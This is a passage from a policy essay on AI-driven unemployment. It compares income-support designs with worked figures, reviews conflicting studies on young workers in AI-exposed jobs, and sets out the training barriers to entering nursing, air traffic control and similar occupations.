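A counterargument is that a guaranteed income makes training for an uncertain job less risky. Suppose a safe job pays $40,000. A job that requires training has an even chance of paying $72,000 or of being automated, which would leave the worker with $22,000 after repaying the cost of training. The average is $47,000, but a cautious person might still choose the safe job. For someone who values each doubling of income equally, the gamble is worth √($72,000 × $22,000), or about $39,800, slightly less than the safe job pays.

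| | Safe job | Value of the gamble to a cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| No support | $40,000 | $39,800 |
| $12,000 a year for everyone | $52,000 | $53,400 |
| Income topped up to $40,000 if the job is automated | $40,000 | $53,700 |

Both the top-up and the universal payment change the decision, but the top-up has a much stronger effect. It costs an average of $9,000 a year per trainee and gives people already in the job no money for leaving. The universal payment costs $12,000 for every adult and is barely enough to change the decision. The trial also provides little evidence for the universal payment, since it found no significant increase in education or training overall, though younger participants may have enrolled in more formal education.

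Under Anthropic's framework, if unemployment reached around 10%, people who had used up their unemployment benefits would receive monthly payments, with more for those who took jobs in shortage fields such as health care and public safety. The extra money would reward people for entering hard jobs rather than for leaving them. But nurses already in their jobs would presumably get nothing extra while working beside newcomers who did.

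*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar that would tax AI use and create jobs in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. Existing nursing homes would benefit if the money paid for more aides there, but they might lose aides if it created separate public jobs at higher wages.

### Could displaced young workers fill the posts?

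Researchers disagree about how much AI has hurt young workers. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) notes that American unemployment has risen more since early 2024 in some less exposed occupations than in those OpenAI considers most at risk.

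The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes work in a shop lowers youth employment in programming without becoming unemployed. The Canadian result is harder to reconcile with the American one, because it suggests that a weak economy may be hurting young people in every kind of job.

The cause matters less to a service that needs recruits than whether able young people now have worse alternatives. If they do, more of them will probably apply for jobs that still require a person, where they would face long training and strict entry rules.

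| Job | Usual time to qualify | Barrier for someone changing career |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | 2 to 3 years, often longer at large facilities | Must be under 31 and pass an aptitude test |
| Reactor operator | 1 to 2 years | Needs a plant to sponsor the licence |
| Registered nurse | 2 years, or 12 to 18 months for some graduates | Needs a place at a nursing school |
| Radiologist | Medical school, then 5 or 6 years | Cost and length of training |

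A 24-year-old who can't find work as a programmer could still try any of these jobs. A 45-year-old accountant is too old to become an air traffic controller and would have fewer years to recover the cost of medical school. Nursing is the most realistic choice for the accountant, but even 52 weeks of unemployment benefits would run out before the end of a two-year course.

More applicants would also do little where a service is short of teachers. The FAA already has plenty of applicants but loses many recruits at the Academy, so a larger pool would help only if the agency could identify those more likely to pass. In nursing, the American Association of Colleges of Nursing counted 65,766 qualified applications that schools turned away in 2023, partly because they had too few teachers and hospital placements. Some of these applications came from people who applied to several schools. Paying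 experienced nurses enough to teach would probably add more nurses than any campaign to persuade displaced office workers to apply.
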